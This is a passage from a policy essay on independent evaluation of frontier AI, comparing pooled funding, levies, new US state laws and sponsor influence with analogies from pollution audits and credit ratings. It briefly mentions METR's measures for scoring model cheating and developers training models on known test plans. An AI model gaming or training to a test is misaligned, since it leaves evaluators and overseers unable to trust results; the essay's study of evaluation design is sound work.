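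In this scheme evaluators, rather than the developer, would draft competing plans and submit them to a central fund, which would choose among them. Because payment would depend partly on following the plan, an evaluator who noticed something unexpected would have some reason to ignore it. A developer could also use a public plan to decide what to train its model for, so the evaluator might have to keep the plan confidential until the test was over.

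### Letting evaluators ask their own questions

Adan and colleagues propose that each participant in a joint test should lead at least one category of harm or family of tasks, including its metrics and scoring. Each would also get computing power and model access directly, under written, multi-year terms. Under this proposal, Kenya could have designed the scorer for Kiswahili as well as the tasks on fraud in the exercises run by government institutes.

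Contracts can give an evaluator inside a company similar freedom, but only if they allow for needs that nobody predicted. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the agreement cover access, security, independence and legal protection, and acknowledges that it may be hard to predict every kind of access an evaluator will need. It also suggests rotating evaluators so that they don't grow too close to a developer. Gujarat already had a three-year limit when most of the false readings in the experiment occurred, so rotation probably does little if the company chooses the next auditor.

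Evaluators who choose their own questions bring biases too. They are likely to choose risks they already know how to test or that their donors care about. If developers can choose their evaluator, the one with the easiest questions may get the most work.

The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, starts from the developers' questions. It describes internal teams that assess a model's capabilities and then its safeguards, with outsiders complementing them "where appropriate". Outsiders may confirm the company's claims or bring different methods. Their work can catch a mistaken claim, but it is less likely to reveal a risk the company made no claim about.

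### Paying through a common fund

Under pooled funding, companies pay into a common fund, which chooses and pays the evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, take as their model Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which grew out of an association that entrepreneurs founded after a boiler explosion in 1865. The plan covers leading AI companies wherever they are based. A company might pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which would be $50 million on spending of $100 billion.

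A voluntary pool depends on its largest contributors. If five developers pay $40 million, $30 million, $15 million, $10 million and $5 million, the largest can remove 40% of the budget by leaving. Kalkar and colleagues therefore prefer a compulsory levy, like the fee that American public companies pay towards the board that oversees their auditors. They contrast this with Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, which still relies on Meta for further money. The Gujarat experiment can't show how companies would react to a levy, because the researchers raised the pool's money themselves.

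A pool also needs rules about what it will pay for. Koivula and Tlaie's fund would decide who qualifies as an assessor and keep a set of approved methods, with advice from industry, academics and non-profits. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum convene the first members and provide the initial funding. A developer could no longer hire a friendly assessor, but it could still influence which methods every assessor used. That influence might matter more because it would affect the whole industry.

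Kalkar and colleagues propose dividing these powers further. Legislators would decide which risks and uses need independent checks, a standards body would write the criteria, and the fund would assign evaluators. Companies could give technical advice but not vote on the awards. This would make it harder for one company to control the whole process, although a company could still lobby the standards body. Most of the new institutions the proposal requires don't exist yet.

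### Reporting several definitions

An evaluator can leave some of the choice of criteria to readers by publishing results under several definitions, as ARC Prize did with its two harnesses and METR with its three ways of scoring cheating. The Gujarat experiment also reported more than one measure. Average emissions fell, but the share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. A government that looked only at compliance would have concluded that more honest audits did almost nothing for pollution. The plants that polluted most made most of the cuts, perhaps because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them, and many evidently still exceeded the limits.

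Publishing both figures doesn't determine which one people will use. OpenAI's launch page, for example, led with the higher of ARC Prize's two scores. When a threshold triggers an action, somebody also has to write a rule for what happens if the definitions disagree, and whoever writes it has much of the power that publishing several definitions was supposed to spread. The model in the invented virus experiment crossed one threshold for "substantial" help but not the other. A rule to act when a model crosses either threshold would be cautious but produce more false alarms, while a rule requiring both would not trigger action on this model.

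### Having outsiders review the threshold

Independent reviewers can examine a threshold before anyone knows which models will cross it. They can ask why it is two rather than 1.5, which baseline applies and how certain the developer must be. METR raised some of these points about Anthropic's definition of acceleration, but only after the company had chosen the threshold and its models were close to it. An earlier review would have made it harder for either side to fit its argument to the result.

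A government can also adopt a threshold that a company drafted. Kalkar and colleagues describe a bill that Anthropic proposed to Congress in 2026. Under the bill, the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The word "imminent" and the list of three causes probably limit the government more than the threshold of 50 deaths, which is not obviously self-serving. A system that wrongly refused benefits to a million people would fall outside the list, even if they lost more than $1 billion.

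Reviewers may also share the developer's assumptions. Kalkar and colleagues cite an analysis in which the Center for Democracy and Technology found that many evaluators move in the same professional circles as developers' staff and share their ideas about AI risk. Such a group could sincerely agree on a threshold that outsiders would dispute. Including people from other fields would help, but they would need enough technical support to challenge the developer's evidence.

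### Who writes the criteria in the new AI rules

At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, a co-author of the Kalkar paper, complained that AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Most of the new American rules deal with the grading. The table draws mainly on Kalkar and colleagues' comparison of the laws and bills.

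| Arrangement | Who writes the criteria | Who applies them |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum | The forum, for evaluators' working conditions | Evaluators and the developers they assess |
| Illinois SB 315, enacted July 2026 | The legislature names the category, catastrophic risk | Outside auditors, every year from 2028 |
| California SB 813, enacted September 2026 | Verifiers document their own methods, which a state agency reviews | Designated verifiers, if a developer wants an evaluation |
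| California AB 1405, enacted September 2026 | No particular risks specified | AI auditors, who must register by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222, enacted May 2026 | The state sets the risk standards | Up to five approved verifiers, in a voluntary pilot |
| Ohio HB 628, a bill | The verifier chooses the risks | Verifiers with a voluntary licence |
| FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress | Congress names catastrophic risk, and CAISI would develop standards | Verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department, twice a year |

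AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues recommend its conflict-of-interest rule, which bars people from assessing a company if they or their immediate family own shares in it. They also cite its account of developers withholding information and demanding very quick results. Better working conditions would make an evaluator's findings more trustworthy, but an evaluator could have all the time and access it needed and still test only the capabilities on the developer's list.

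Illinois has the only enacted law in the table that requires audits of developers. Auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent", but Kalkar and colleagues list no authority that approves them. If developers choose and pay the auditors, the arrangement will resemble Gujarat's old system in that respect. The legislature has chosen the broad category, "catastrophic risk", but it still needs detailed tests and thresholds. If those come from each developer's safety framework, the auditor may end up confirming that a company followed its own rules.

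California's two laws are mainly about credentials. Under SB 813 a verifier must show expertise, independence and documented methods, but no developer has to hire one. A developer that wants an evaluation could choose the verifier whose methods suit it best. The auditor registry could help customers check an auditor's background, but it doesn't give auditors a common definition of harm.

Connecticut separates the two powers most clearly, because the state writes the standards and the verifiers apply them. Passing can also support a company's case in civil lawsuits, so the state's choice of risks may affect what happens in court. Ohio's bill would give both powers to the verifier. That might bring in risks no legislator had considered, but it could also reward verifiers for choosing easy ones. Ohio could revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete, but that is weak protection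 against a list of risks that was too narrow from the start.

### Funds, foundations and governments are sponsors too

When someone other than the developer pays for an evaluation, that funder gains influence over its questions. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe this in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, drawing on the experience of Eticas, a group that audits AI systems. Eticas carried out thirteen assessments in Africa, Asia and the Pacific with GIZ, Germany's development agency. It adapted its method to GIZ's programme and does not call the results audits, because the work was lighter than its full procedure. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also report that funding conditions sometimes prevented Eticas from using a consistent method across its work.

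Public money did not guarantee publication either. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned Eticas to audit a Brazilian hospital system, and Eticas published the audit. Two other audits of national government systems in Latin America, one for child welfare and one for matching people to jobs, were finished but never released. The child-welfare system scored 3.9 million children, and the audit's finding that in practice it detected poverty went unpublished for years.

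Galdon Clavell and Magaard nevertheless want development banks and foundations to make independent evaluation a condition of their funding. Where no regulator requires evaluation, these funders may be the only ones able to do so. Eticas would gain from such a rule, as other evaluators would gain from a levy that paid for their work. These interests are a reason to check the details of the evaluators' proposals, but their evidence about existing funders remains valid.

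Governments can be just as selective, as the White House was when it asked CAISI to look for Chinese propaganda. A levy-funded body under the same government might take no fees from developers and still receive a one-sided brief.

### One sponsor or several

Sponsors who want different answers can correct one another, as French unions and rival drug companies did. Readers can then see in one sponsor's figures what another left out. A single funding pool removes some conflicts of interest, but it can also remove this disagreement, because every evaluator has to follow the same approved methods.

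Competition between evaluators does not have this benefit if they all depend on the same kind of customer. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and Kalkar and colleagues recount that a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies rating the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. The investor-paid agency had interests of its own, but the comparison showed where each customer's influence was likely to be strongest.

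Sponsors with different interests can also pay for research jointly. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry both fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. Separate committees, independent of the funders, oversee and review the research. Neither funder can design a study to suit only itself, but the arrangement offers less protection when both would prefer to avoid a question. Kalkar and colleagues recommend the institute as a model because of its structure, but they do not compare its findings with those of other research bodies.

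Using several sets of criteria makes results harder to compare. Suppose one government counts the cyberattacks that a model completes alone, and another counts those that a beginner completes with the model's help. Model A scores 30% on the first measure and 10% on the second, while model B scores 20% and 40%. The first government would consider A more dangerous, and the second would consider B more dangerous. Both could be right, but a company that had to satisfy both would need two sets of tests, and nobody could combine the scores without deciding how much each kind of attack matters.

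Governments are trying to reduce this problem with common guidance. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) offers outside evaluators advice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the renamed network of government institutes that ran the three joint tests. Britain's AI Security Institute also summarises advice from individual members. Canada's institute wants evaluators to state their purpose and method clearly while withholding details that would help people misuse a model or train it on the test. France's advises evaluators with limited resources to start from the decision that the result will inform. This is sensible, but it gives whoever makes the decision a strong influence over the test, as the dam-building agencies had over which benefits to count.

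If sponsors used a common set of tests and could add their own, their results would remain partly comparable. With 1,200 attempts and a success rate near 50%, a single shared test has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Dividing the attempts equally among four sponsors' categories raises the margin to about six points each. If half the attempts go to a shared test and the rest are split equally among the four sponsors' own tests, the margin is about four points for the shared test and eight for each of the others. The sponsors would still have to agree on the shared test, and those with the most money or staff would probably have the most influence over it.
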